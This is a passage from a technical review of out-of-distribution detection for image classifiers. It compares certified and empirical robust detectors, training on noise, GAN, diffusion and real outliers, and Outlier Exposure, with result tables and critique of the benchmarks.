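OE's zeros mean only that no useful bound was available, but attacks lowered its AUROC to 0.027 or less on all four families. How much accuracy GOOD loses depends on the comparison. In the 2020 experiments, GOOD₈₀ reached 90.1% on CIFAR-10, the same as ordinary training of the same architecture. A standard modern architecture reaches 95%, but GOOD needs one that interval bounds can handle. On CIFAR-100, Meinke and colleagues couldn't get GOOD above 25% accuracy with the CIFAR-10 settings. ProoD reached 77.2%, about the same as OE, though ProoD's guaranteed AUROC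 was only 0.09 to 0.23.

ProoD also worked on larger photographs. For a classifier of nine kinds of animal with 97.3% accuracy, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.575 on flowers, 0.674 on aircraft and 0.657 on cars. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 photographs was still 0.392 at ε = 8/255, a radius three times as large as the one used in training.

These guarantees are modest, and a tighter method of proof than interval bounds could raise them by at most 0.014 in the main tests, because the best attacks came that close to ProoD's guaranteed AUROC. One reason the guarantees are modest is a compromise in ProoD's design. The discriminator is trained as if worst-case outliers were at least as common as normal inputs, so its estimates of p(in|x) tend to be low even for normal inputs. To correct for this, Meinke and colleagues add a constant to g before training the classifier.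 For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which would turn the −2.2 of the earlier example into 0.8. The limit on p(in|x′) would rise from 0.10 to 0.69, and the limit on confidence from 0.19 to 0.72.

An outlier with a confidence of 0.72 still ranks below most photographs that the classifier recognises, so the guaranteed AUROC can be above 0.5. But a working threshold has to accept nearly all normal inputs, including the ones the classifier is least sure about. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ProoD wrongly accepted 9.1% of unmodified house numbers. Its guaranteed upper bound on this rate, the FPR95, was 100%, and attacks did get every house number accepted. Meinke and colleagues conclude that no method then available could give useful bounds on FPR95.

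### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) also divides the field this way, describing empirical defences as lacking formal guarantees and GOOD and ProoD as providing them. Most progress since then has been in empirical defences.

ACET searches only for altered outliers that gain confidence. HALO (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) also searches for small changes that make a normal image resemble an outlier, an attack to which ACET remains vulnerable. Averaged over the datasets of a standard benchmark, HALO scored 3.15 AUROC points higher than the next best method on unaltered images and 6.79 points higher when the attacker altered only the outliers. The researchers also tested attacks transferred from other models, which helps when flat gradients hinder direct attacks, but their results still depend on which failures the attacks could find.

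Networks without such training remain easy to fool. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) write in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that state-of-the-art detectors are still highly susceptible to attack. Their method, ROSS, needs no retraining. It adds random noise to an image many times, computes a detection score for each copy and takes the median, with a bonus if the score is high and varies little between copies. They report gains of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods under attack and describe the resistance as empirical. ROSS changes only the score used to decide whether to reject an image. It doesn't help systems that use the classifier's confidence directly, because the classifier can be as overconfident as before.

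*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers detectors that keep learning from the inputs they receive, and certifies their false positive rate when some of those inputs are contaminated. Unlike the guarantees of GOOD and ProoD, this certificate doesn't limit a classifier's confidence around a given image. In the paper's tests, the attacker moved each outlier up to 90% of the way towards a normal example, and the false positive rate never rose. But the attacker moved the outliers in the network's feature space, and the paper leaves attacks optimised over pixels to future work.

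## From training on noise to unseen kinds of images

ACET searches only near noise images, and no photograph of a classroom lies that close to one. If a classifier trained this way is still unsure about classrooms, it must have learned something broader than what its training noise looks like. Hein and colleagues tested for this by running their classifiers on whole datasets of real images not used in training.

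The training noise consists of soft blotches without lines or fine texture. Half of it starts with the pixel values of training images, so classifiers for different tasks train on slightly different noise. Because none of it contains an object or an outline, every dataset of real images counts as an unseen family, while new blotches belong to the training family.

### Where confidence fell and where it stayed

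Each cell below gives the MMC after ordinary training, CEDA and ACET, in that order. The ideal MMC is 0.10 for the first two classifiers and 0.01 for the third. The ImageNet photographs exclude classes similar to those in CIFAR-10.

| Outlier family | House-number classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | – | 0.800 / 0.327 / 0.263 | 0.570 / 0.290 / 0.234 |
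| Classrooms | 0.722 / 0.364 / 0.148 | 0.738 / 0.735 / 0.745 | 0.592 / 0.581 / 0.554 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.732 / 0.551 / 0.435 | – | 0.560 / 0.547 / 0.530 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.730 / 0.527 / 0.414 | 0.764 / 0.761 / 0.764 | – |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.725 / 0.574 / 0.368 | 0.757 / 0.749 / 0.744 | 0.531 / 0.504 / 0.492 |

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, training on noise helped with only one of four image families. The ranking metrics show the same pattern. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ACET reduced the share of house-number images accepted from 78.3% to 11.8%, but the share of classroom images rose slightly, from 66.7% to 67.7%. Average confidence on CIFAR-10's own test images stayed at 0.95 under all three methods, so the drop for house numbers doesn't come from a general loss of confidence.

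The house-number classifier became less confident on all four families, though only the classrooms came close to the ideal. The digit classifier had mixed results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, its MMC fell from 0.654 to 0.373 with CEDA and 0.239 with ACET. On grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, it fell from 0.492 to 0.105 with CEDA and 0.101 with ACET. The highest confidence on any of these photographs was 0.40 with ACET, compared with 0.996 after ordinary training. But on EMNIST's handwritten letters, the MMC fell only from 0.821 to 0.787 with CEDA and 0.752 with ACET.

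Some of the confidence on letters is justified, because a handwritten "o" or "i" can look exactly like a 0 or a 1. Hein and colleagues also looked at the letters "a" to "d", and those with the highest confidence resembled digits too. But the average can be much lower than 0.75 despite this resemblance. The digit classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained with GOOD averaged 0.271 on letters, and its training outliers contained no letters either.

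ACET mostly lowered confidence further where CEDA had already lowered it. On images of classrooms, for example, ACET's search lowered the house-number classifier's confidence from 0.364 to 0.148 but did not lower the CIFAR-10 classifier's. The search may have helped because it changes pixels individually, which gives the noise sharper detail than the original blotches and a wider range of patterns.

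### Three possible explanations

Noise training may work better when the classifier's task is easy, but task difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The digit classifier misclassifies fewer than 1% of digits, yet noise training didn't make it unsure about letters. The CIFAR-100 classifier has an error rate of 32%, and its confidence on house numbers still fell by more than half.

Resemblance to the noise might explain why low confidence extends to some kinds of images, but it does not explain why classifiers differ on the same images. House numbers in these small images are often blurry and have few colours, so they are closer to soft blotches than classrooms are. All the classifiers trained on nearly the same noise, so if resemblance were the explanation, they should all have similar confidence on classrooms. Under ACET, however, average confidence on classrooms was 0.148 for the house-number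 classifier and 0.745 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Since the photographs were the same, the difference must come from the classifiers and their tasks.

Hein and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to reduce when the outliers have a similar image structure to the training data, as letters do to digits and classrooms to CIFAR-10 images. This fits most of the results if "similar" doesn't mean similar in content. Confidence stayed near 0.75 on both the classrooms and the ImageNet test set, even though CIFAR-10 has no class for rooms or furniture and the ImageNet set excluded classes that resembled CIFAR-10's. Like CIFAR-10, both sets consist of ordinary photographs, full of edges, shading and texture.

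The two kinds of resemblance may work together. The penalty trains a network to distinguish noise from its training images, and the easiest way to do that depends on both the noise and the images. A CIFAR-10 network might only need to detect sharp edges and texture. A classroom would then get high confidence, as a photograph does, while a blurry house number would get low confidence, as noise does. A house-number network might have to detect the strokes of a digit, which classrooms lack. This is a conjecture, since Hein and colleagues did not examine which features their networks used. It also doesn't explain why the house-number classifier's confidence under ACET was 0.148 on classrooms but 0.435 on CIFAR-10 photographs, since neither set contains digits.

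### A second experiment with the same noise

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (*Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2021) trained networks on the same kind of smoothed noise with OE's penalty. They also trained the same architecture on small ImageNet photographs, and comparing the two helps distinguish between the explanations. The table gives the FPR95 (here, the share of outliers accepted) of their CIFAR-10 classifiers.

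| Outlier family | No training outliers | Smoothed noise | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 34.5% | 7.3% | 10.0% |
| Classrooms | 53.3% | 49.0% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 61.2% | 58.2% | 57.8% |
| Grey clothing | 42.4% | 44.9% | 26.8% |
| Unsmoothed noise | 87.7% | 26.7% | 0.0% |

Training on noise made little difference for classrooms or CIFAR-100 photographs, but the last column suggests that the reasons differ. Training on photographs nearly halved the share of classrooms accepted, so a CIFAR-10 classifier can learn to tell classrooms from its own classes, but it did not learn this from noise. Neither kind of training outlier helped much with CIFAR-100 photographs, as one would expect if those photographs are hard to reject because they resemble the training classes.

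Noise training didn't help to detect the grey clothing either, although a shirt on a black background looks nothing like an animal or a vehicle. This is further evidence that being unlike the classes isn't enough for an image to be detected. Unlike the blotches, the clothing pictures have crisp outlines and no colour. Training on photographs can have similar gaps. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), it did not improve a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of handwritten digits.

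The unsmoothed noise is the most direct test of smoothness. It consists of independent, uniformly random pixels, as half of Hein and colleagues' noise does before the blur and rescaling, and it resembles no class in any of the tasks. After training on smoothed noise, the CIFAR-10 classifier still accepted 26.7% of it and the CIFAR-100 classifier 73.3%, while the classifiers of digits and house numbers accepted 0.7% and 0.0%. Leaving out the blur and rescaling therefore undid much of the benefit on the harder tasks. This is also the best evidence that task difficulty matters, but it is imperfect because the classifiers already differed without any training outliers, when the CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 97.6% of this noise and the house-number classifier only 30.0%.

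Neither group varied the contrast of the noise separately from its blur, so these data can't distinguish their effects. A more direct test would be to blur the classroom photographs, or lower their contrast, and see whether the classifier's confidence falls. The results also average over repeated predictions rather than repeated training runs, so a change of two or three percentage points could be due to chance.

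Averages over test families can make noise training look more general than it is. For CIFAR-100, Kristiadi and colleagues report that the average FPR95 fell from 81.0% to 60.1%. That average matches the individual figures only if it includes new smoothed noise, the same family used in training, which had an FPR95 of zero. Over the three families of real images (classrooms, CIFAR-10 photographs and grey clothing), the average went from 75.9% to 75.7%.

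### Corrupted copies of training images

Hendrycks and colleagues report that training on noise-distorted outliers failed to help with unseen families on complex image tasks. They made these outliers by adding Gaussian noise to in-distribution images, a milder corruption than shuffling the pixels, which destroys whatever the image showed. They give no figures, but their explanation, that the network memorised the noise pattern, is plausible. A grainy picture of a truck still shows a truck, so the grain is the only reason for the network to spread the probability evenly, and that reason is absent from a clean photograph of an unfamiliar scene such as a classroom.

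This failure differs from CEDA's failure on classrooms because CEDA at least reduced confidence on house numbers and clothing. Both failures show that a network can satisfy the penalty by learning one simple statistic, if that statistic separates the training outliers from the in-distribution data. The penalty then does not train the network to use others.

### Outliers from a GAN

A generator that learns to produce outliers close to the training classes should make such shortcuts less useful. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues trained a classifier together with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their method steers the generated images towards the boundaries between the classifier's classes and trains the classifier to have low confidence on those images.

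Lee and colleagues tuned the networks separately for each family of test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code with its default settings and tested a single classifier on every family, since no one can know in advance what a deployed system will encounter. They then fine-tuned the classifier with OE on real images from 80 Million Tiny Images. FPR95 here is the share of normal images falsely flagged. All figures are averages over the test families.

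| Task and metric | Ordinary training | GAN outliers | GAN outliers, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 0.672 | 0.693 | 0.779 |

The GAN outliers had little effect. On CIFAR-10, they slightly improved the overall ranking but increased false alarms at the strict threshold. Lee and colleagues' method might do better with tuning, but tuning it requires examples of the outliers it will later face. The large gains came only with the real images, though the final classifier had trained on both kinds of outlier, so its results don't isolate the effect of the real ones.

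### Later work with synthetic outliers

Synthetic outliers have since become more useful, mainly because they have become more like real images. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), some CIFAR-100 classifiers were trained with synthetic outliers close to the CIFAR-100 classes. They detected Tiny ImageNet photographs, which were not used in training, better than classifiers trained with real CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. Images of house numbers were the least useful training outliers, though still better than none. The paper attributes the result to the synthetic images' similarity to the classes in meaning and appearance, even where they show no real object. But Tiny ImageNet also consists of everyday photographs, so the test provides little evidence about more remote kinds of images.

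More recent methods generate outliers with diffusion models, which learn to produce images from large collections of real pictures. In *Dream the Impossible* (2023), a CIFAR-100 classifier trained on 100,000 generated outliers had an FPR95 of 40.3%, compared with 54.3% for one trained on 300,000 real images. Its AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.902 against 0.913. Gaussian noise was again a poor source of outliers, because adding it to the numerical representation of a class name tended to produce images that either still belonged to the class or were very different from it.

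*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the features of training images near a boundary between classes, pushes them across it, and turns the results into images with a diffusion model. The paper reports that this lowers the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 40.3% to 10.7%. As with the noise experiments, the average doesn't show which families improved.

These successes are consistent with the failures of noise and GANs. A GAN trained on CIFAR-10 learns only from CIFAR-10, whereas a pretrained diffusion model brings in information from a far larger set of real photographs. However, *GOOD* (2025), which is unrelated to the certified method of the same name, lists as a limitation that the pretrained model may affect the diversity of the outliers.

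Some recent methods use synthetic outliers but do not train the network to have low confidence on them. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) assigns unfamiliar objects to an extra class. *BootOOD*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), uses the length of the feature vector in the network's last hidden layer. Late in training, the average feature vectors of the classes tend to have equal lengths and point in evenly spread directions, measured from their common centre. An equal mixture of two of these average vectors is then shorter than either, and with ten classes it is two-thirds as long. BootOOD creates such mixtures as synthetic outliers during training and teaches the network to give outliers shorter feature vectors.

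The researchers tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on real photographs from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The FPR95 was 31.3% when they used the length of the feature vector as the score and 62.3% when they used the same network's softmax confidence. On CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 98.8% for length and 53.3% for confidence. A network can thus learn features that separate unseen photographs from its classes better than its confidence does.

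## From real auxiliary data to unseen outlier families

Training on smoothed noise barely changed the share of classroom images that a CIFAR-10 classifier accepted, while training on ImageNet photographs nearly halved it. OE relies on a large, varied collection of real images training a network to give low confidence to many kinds of image that the collection lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on about twice as many outlier families as most earlier papers used, and kept the test images out of training.

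### Results by family

The two CIFAR classifiers used Tiny Images as training outliers. Two classifiers of larger images, one for the 200 object classes in Tiny ImageNet and one for the 365 scene classes in Places365, used ImageNet-22K photographs.

FPR95 here is the share of normal images that the detector falsely flags. Averaged over the test families, it fell with OE from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10, from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, from 66.3% to 14.0% for Tiny ImageNet, and from 63.5% to 28.2% for Places365. Each cell below gives FPR95 in percent, before and after OE.

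| Test family | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4 / 0.7 | 54.3 / 12.1 | 72.6 / 45.4 | 37.1 / 9.4 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.6 / 0.5 | 39.0 / 17.1 | 51.7 / 49.0 | 60.4 / 13.5 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 16.2 / 0.6 | 58.0 / 12.1 | 79.4 / 0.0 | 73.7 / 0.1 |
| Textures | 42.8 / 12.2 | 71.5 / 54.4 | 76.4 / 4.8 | 84.1 / 49.9 |
| House numbers | 28.8 / 4.8 | 69.3 / 42.9 | 52.3 / 0.4 | 19.9 / 0.0 |
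| Scenes from Places365 | 47.5 / 17.3 | 70.4 / 49.8 | 63.6 / 0.4 | – |
| Scenes from LSUN | 38.7 / 12.1 | 74.0 / 57.5 | 67.0 / 0.4 | – |
| Closest family | 43.5 / 28.0 | 64.9 / 62.1 | 67.3 / 11.6 | 87.3 / 87.5 |

Each pixel value in Rademacher noise is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The closest outlier family is the other CIFAR dataset for each CIFAR classifier, other ImageNet classes for the Tiny ImageNet classifier, and 69 kinds of scene not in Places365 for the Places365 classifier.

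For CIFAR-10, the average combines near-perfect results on synthetic images with weaker ones on real images. The average false alarm rate fell from 26% to 0.6% on the synthetic noise and blobs, and from 40% to 15% on the five families of real images. Catching CIFAR-100 photographs still meant flagging 28% of normal images.

The CIFAR-100 average is even less representative. FPR95 fell by 37 percentage points on synthetic images, by 17 on real ones, and by only 3 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The Places365 classifier got no better at detecting unfamiliar scenes. When it catches 95% of them, it still flags almost nine in ten familiar scenes.

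For Tiny ImageNet, FPR95 on the other ImageNet classes fell from 67.3% to 11.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every ImageNet-1K image from the training outliers, so no test image appeared in training. But the training and test outliers still share a source, so this result is weaker evidence of transfer to a new family than the results on house numbers or textures.

The house-number classifier showed the furthest transfer between kinds of real image. Its training outliers were ordinary web photographs, yet FPR95 fell from 11.4% to 0.3% on icons and emojis and from 6.4% to 0.1% on photographed letters. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed number icons and letters that look like digits, so the remaining images lie outside the classes. However, the starting rates were already low, and this was the easiest of their image tasks.

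### From photographs to noise

Outlier training transfers better from photographs to noise than from noise to photographs. Training on noise did little to improve detection of classroom images, but training on photographs cut the CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 on Rademacher noise from 47.6% to 0.5%. Web photographs look nothing like Rademacher noise, so the Wasserstein bound on the gap between training and test outliers gives no reason to expect the improvement.

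A plausible explanation is that the network has fewer shortcuts for recognising photographs as outliers than for recognising noise. Web photographs have the same edges, colours and shading as the training images, so the network has to use features more specific to its classes. Noise lacks these class-specific features too. This is a conjecture, because Hendrycks and colleagues didn't examine what their networks had learned.

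Learned low confidence does not always extend to unseen outliers. After Outlier Exposure (OE), the Tiny ImageNet classifier detected scenes and house numbers almost perfectly but hardly improved on Rademacher noise, and its AUROC on Gaussian noise was only 0.765. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced confidence with a score that uses all 200 class probabilities, the AUROC on Gaussian noise rose to 0.971.

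That score is the OE penalty, the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. Suppose a noise image and a photograph both get a confidence (largest class probability) of 0.4. The noise image has the remaining 0.6 spread evenly over the other 199 classes, while the photograph has 0.3 and 0.2 on two similar classes and 0.1 spread over the remaining 197. Their confidence is the same, but the cross-entropy is 5.8 for the noise and 7.5 for the photograph, against a minimum of 5.3 for an even split. So the network had learned more about noise than its confidence showed, though a system that uses only the confidence doesn't benefit from this.

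Hendrycks and colleagues used uniform noise and altered copies of normal images to help choose λ, so noise wasn't completely new to the experiment. But they chose the same value, 0.5, for every image task, and that choice is unlikely to explain an improvement as large as the one on Rademacher noise.

### How low the confidence gets

Calibration concerns the level of confidence rather than the ranking. Hendrycks and colleagues measured it on an equal mixture of normal images and outliers, counting every prediction on an outlier as wrong. They first rescaled each classifier's logits by a constant fitted on held-out data. Then they sorted the predictions by confidence into groups of about 100 and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. With OE, the root mean square gap fell from 19.4% to 9.3% for CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% for CIFAR-100.

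Even an ideal classifier would have some calibration error here, because an even split over ten classes still puts 10% confidence in an answer that is certain to be wrong. If every outlier got an even split and the confidence on normal images were perfectly calibrated, the error would be 7.1%, and the CIFAR-10 classifier came fairly close to that. With 100 classes, the same calculation gives 0.7%, far below the measured 8.2%. Some of that gap may come from the normal images, but the gap is consistent with the ranking results, which also improved much less for CIFAR-100.

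### Variety and closeness

How far low confidence spreads depends on which outliers the network trains on. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of classes from CIFAR-100 and measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that get flagged. The tests had one outlier for every five normal images, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

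Ten outlier classes gave an average AUPR of 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%. In the main experiment, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an AUPR of 59.2%, and the one trained with Tiny Images outliers had 90.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the first few classes, but fifty everyday categories don't work as well as a broad web collection.

More classes usually mean more images, and the paper doesn't mention holding the number of images constant. Two of its other findings suggest that variety matters separately. Reducing the outlier set to 50,000 images from Tiny Images barely changed detection. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images also come from Tiny Images but cover only ten classes. Using them as outliers hardly improved detection for a CIFAR-100 classifier.

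*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a classifier trained to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with a third class for everything else. The only training examples for the third class were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. The experiment is only an analogy for OE, because this network learned an extra class rather than learning to spread its probability evenly across the known classes on outliers. But the same problem applies to any method that learns from just two kinds of outlier.

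How close the outliers are to the task also matters, and closeness can help or hurt. Hendrycks and colleagues got much better detection for text when they preprocessed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the in-distribution text. Without this step, the network could satisfy the penalty by relying on superficial differences in format. The same kind of shortcut made noise a poor source of outliers for photographs.

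But concentrating on difficult outliers can worsen detection of others. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network, detection improved on the hardest test families but became slightly worse on noise. Training mostly on near misses may not require the network to learn the simpler cues that identify noise. DivOE later had a related problem when it replaced all of its training outliers with harder versions.

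### Low confidence on inputs that belong to a class

Low confidence can also spread too far, to images of classes the classifier should still recognize. A classifier that becomes unsure about a truck because it was photographed in fog is less useful. This is one of the main objections to OE in the 2025 critique.

The researchers trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with ordinary training and one with OE, using outliers from TIN-597, a set of photographs from the OpenOOD benchmark. Training started from scratch and ran for 100 epochs, with 256 outliers for every 128 normal images in the OE batches. They measured detection on six outlier families and accuracy on three datasets that contain CIFAR-10's classes in an altered form. STL-10 and CINIC-10 have other photographs of the same kinds of animal and vehicle, and CIFAR-10-C has test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur,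 fog and pixelation.

OE improved detection on most of the outlier families, but it didn't help with MNIST's handwritten digits. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on the altered datasets, and it also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

It seems hard to predict whether OE will work on an outlier family just from how much it differs from the training photographs. The critique suggests that MNIST was too different from natural photographs, but a large difference doesn't always prevent OE from working. Rademacher noise is at least as different, and OE nearly eliminated false alarms on it for CIFAR-10. Training on photographs also helped Kristiadi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier reject greyscale images of clothing, which, like MNIST digits, are pale shapes on a black background.

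The loss of accuracy is the more serious result. Accuracy falls only if the class with the highest probability changes, and lower confidence alone doesn't cause that. The change happens more easily when the probabilities are nearly even.

OE may not always reduce accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues found that fine-tuning with OE raised the CIFAR-10 error rate only from 5.16% to 5.27%, and training with OE from scratch lowered it to 4.26%. The critique's drop in accuracy on ordinary images may therefore be due to its particular outliers or training settings. However, the 2018 paper compares accuracy only on ordinary test images, so the comparison doesn't bear on the objection about altered ones.

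The choice of outliers may have made the losses on STL-10 and CINIC-10 worse. Both datasets contain ImageNet photographs, and TIN-597 also comes from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to assign low confidence to images from ImageNet. This wouldn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

A text result from Hendrycks and colleagues illustrates the same ambiguity. One of their classifiers decides whether film reviews are positive or negative, and one of its test families is IMDB, another collection of film reviews for sentiment classification. OE raised the AUROC on IMDB from 0.543 to 0.859. This is a large improvement in outlier detection, but it means the classifier has become less confident about film reviews, the kind of text it is meant to classify.

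The critique also gives a reason to doubt that any single set of outliers can be enough. It examines networks trained on ImageNet and identifies the directions in feature space that best separate normal images from one outlier dataset. Keeping only the best 32 directions improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. These networks had no OE training, so the result concerns the features that ordinary classifiers learn, but it shows that the features needed for one outlier family may be of little use for another.

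### Extrapolating from the outliers at hand

If the available outliers are too narrow, one option is to alter them during training. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, call their version DivOE. It combines OE with a search like ACET's:

1. Take a batch of real outliers and select a fraction r of them.
2. Search around each selected image, within ε per pixel, for a version with a higher OE penalty.
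3. Apply the penalty to the altered images and to the untouched ones, and train on both together with the normal images.

Unlike ACET, DivOE keeps some of the original outliers in each batch, because altering all of them could make detection worse than altering only some. If the alterations are large (a large ε), DivOE could also lose its advantage over plain OE.

Zhu and colleagues describe this as extrapolation beyond the given outliers towards the boundary with the normal data. Their supporting theorem concerns a linear classifier for a simple mixture of Gaussian clusters, so it does not guarantee that a deep network will recognise a new family of outliers.

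DivOE's measured gains are small but consistent. In this and the following experiments, FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted, so it isn't comparable with the 2018 figures. With Tiny ImageNet as the source of outliers, DivOE lowered FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.7% for CIFAR-10 and from 27.7% to 24.8% for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, with outliers from the larger ImageNet-21K collection, FPR95 fell from 61.9% to 60.1%. DivOE also helped when Zhu and colleagues added it to five other methods that train on outliers. FPR95 usually fell by one to four points, although for one method it fell from 30.7% to 20.3% on CIFAR-100.

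Shen and colleagues reprint the CIFAR-10 results for each test family:

| Test family | Ordinary training | OE | DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.3% | 21.8% | 12.3% |
| Scenes from Places365 | 60.8% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Scenes from iSUN | 56.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Scenes from LSUN, resized | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scenes from LSUN, cropped | 30.6% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

DivOE's whole advantage comes from textures. On Places365, where OE has by far the most room to improve, DivOE made no difference. This is roughly what one would expect from a search that stays close to each original image. It can produce new outliers near the original ones, and it may change their fine texture, but it can't turn a photograph of an object into one of a landscape.

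LSUN and Places365 both consist of photographs of scenes, yet in the table OE accepted at most 1% of LSUN images and 45% of Places365 images. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment with Tiny Images outliers, the two families had similar results, 12.1% and 17.3% by their measure. Subject matter alone can hardly explain why the gap was so much larger in the first experiment.

Preparing the images may have left traces. If Tiny ImageNet and LSUN photographs look alike after being shrunk to 32×32 pixels, the network could recognise the traces and ignore the scenes. Neither paper tests this. If it is true, OE's perfect scores on two of the five families, which pull the average down to 13.8%, are weak evidence about scenes in general.

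### Newer tests, and what counts as unseen

A test image can be new in several ways. It may be absent from the training outliers even though they include similar subjects or images from the same collection. Its subject may also have appeared in the network's pretraining data. Recent evaluations usually exclude the test images themselves from the training outliers but leave some of the other overlaps.

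In Shen and colleagues' main ImageNet experiment, the training outliers come from ImageNet-21K, and the test families are photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist, two collections of scenes, and textures. The paper reports no check for subjects that appear in both the training and the test outliers, so shared subjects may have helped OE. It still accepted 61.9% of the test outliers, compared with 75.2% for ordinary training.

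They also ran a test with 100 ImageNet classes as the task and 800 other ImageNet classes as the training outliers. Both groups come from the same dataset, so the network can't use the easy cue of how the photographs were collected or resized, and has to separate them by what they show. On the same four test families as before, OE had an FPR95 of 69.2% and an AUROC of 0.858.

The ranking is therefore decent on average, but a threshold that accepts nearly all normal images also accepts more than two-thirds of unseen outliers. OE's contribution is unknown because there is no result for ordinary training on the same 100 classes. The comparison with 61.9% also doesn't isolate the effect of a shared source, because that classifier had 1,000 classes.

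Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, performs better in most of their tests, but it doesn't rely on low confidence. It learns two low-dimensional subspaces of the network's feature space, one for normal images and one for training outliers. For a new image, it measures how much of the feature vector each subspace fails to reproduce. If the outlier subspace reproduces the features well and the normal one doesn't, the image is probably an outlier.

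RecOE had an FPR95 of 4.4% for CIFAR-10 and 36.3% for ImageNet. On the CIFAR-10 task, it accepted 8.3% of the Places365 scenes, while OE and DivOE accepted 45%. Training on the same outliers can evidently teach a model what it needs to reject many of these scenes, but OE's penalty didn't make the model's confidence reflect this information.

The improvement isn't uniform. On the test with 100 ImageNet classes, RecOE's FPR95 of 63.6% was better than OE's, but its AUROC of 0.808 was worse. On the main ImageNet task, RecOE accepted 55.1% of textures, while Mahalanobis++, which uses distances in feature space and no training outliers, accepted 5.7%. A method trained on outliers can therefore perform poorly on a family that a method trained without them detects well. Shen and colleagues note that there are still no guarantees for unseen outliers.

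In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested OE on a more practical problem, a classifier that labels photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a collection of images on which ImageNet classifiers are confidently wrong. The test families were cars, textures and flowers. Flowers are the most relevant because an orchard camera will certainly photograph some.

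The table gives the AUROC on each family, along with accuracy averaged equally over the five classes.

| Method | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.4% | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| OE | 93.6% | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra outlier class | 94.4% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Before OE, the classifier tended to be more confident about cars and flowers than about apple leaves. OE reversed this for both families without lowering accuracy. But the FPR95 on flowers was still 84.7%, which is poor whichever group counts as positive.

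Energy fine-tuning trains on the same outliers but uses a different score, −log Σ exp(fₖ). Confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, but this score also depends on their overall level. A network can therefore learn to give outliers high energy while remaining confident about them, so the method's success doesn't show that low confidence spread to flowers.

The nearly perfect results for the extra outlier class are more likely due to the training procedure than to labelled outliers. Shah treats these results as an approximate upper bound because the method has access to labelled outliers, but OE and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 photographs, and none of the three methods trained on cars, textures or flowers from the test sets. The network with the extra class started again from ImageNet weights, while OE fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier at a much lower learning rate.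 When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained both kinds of method in the same way, they found almost no difference between them.

The result also seems to contradict the critique's experiment with keyboards and porcupines, where an extra class worked only for outliers similar to those used in training. Shah's outliers were far more varied than cups and skyscrapers, and the task, which covered only apple leaves, was much narrower than most. A network that has learned what an apple leaf looks like may be able to reject nearly everything else.

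Pretraining probably helped as well. The network began with ImageNet weights, and ImageNet has classes for sports cars and daisies, so the network already had features for recognising cars and flowers. The outlier training may only have taught it to lower its confidence when it detects those features. Shah says that none of the test families appeared in training, which is a fair description of the outliers but not of the pretraining data.

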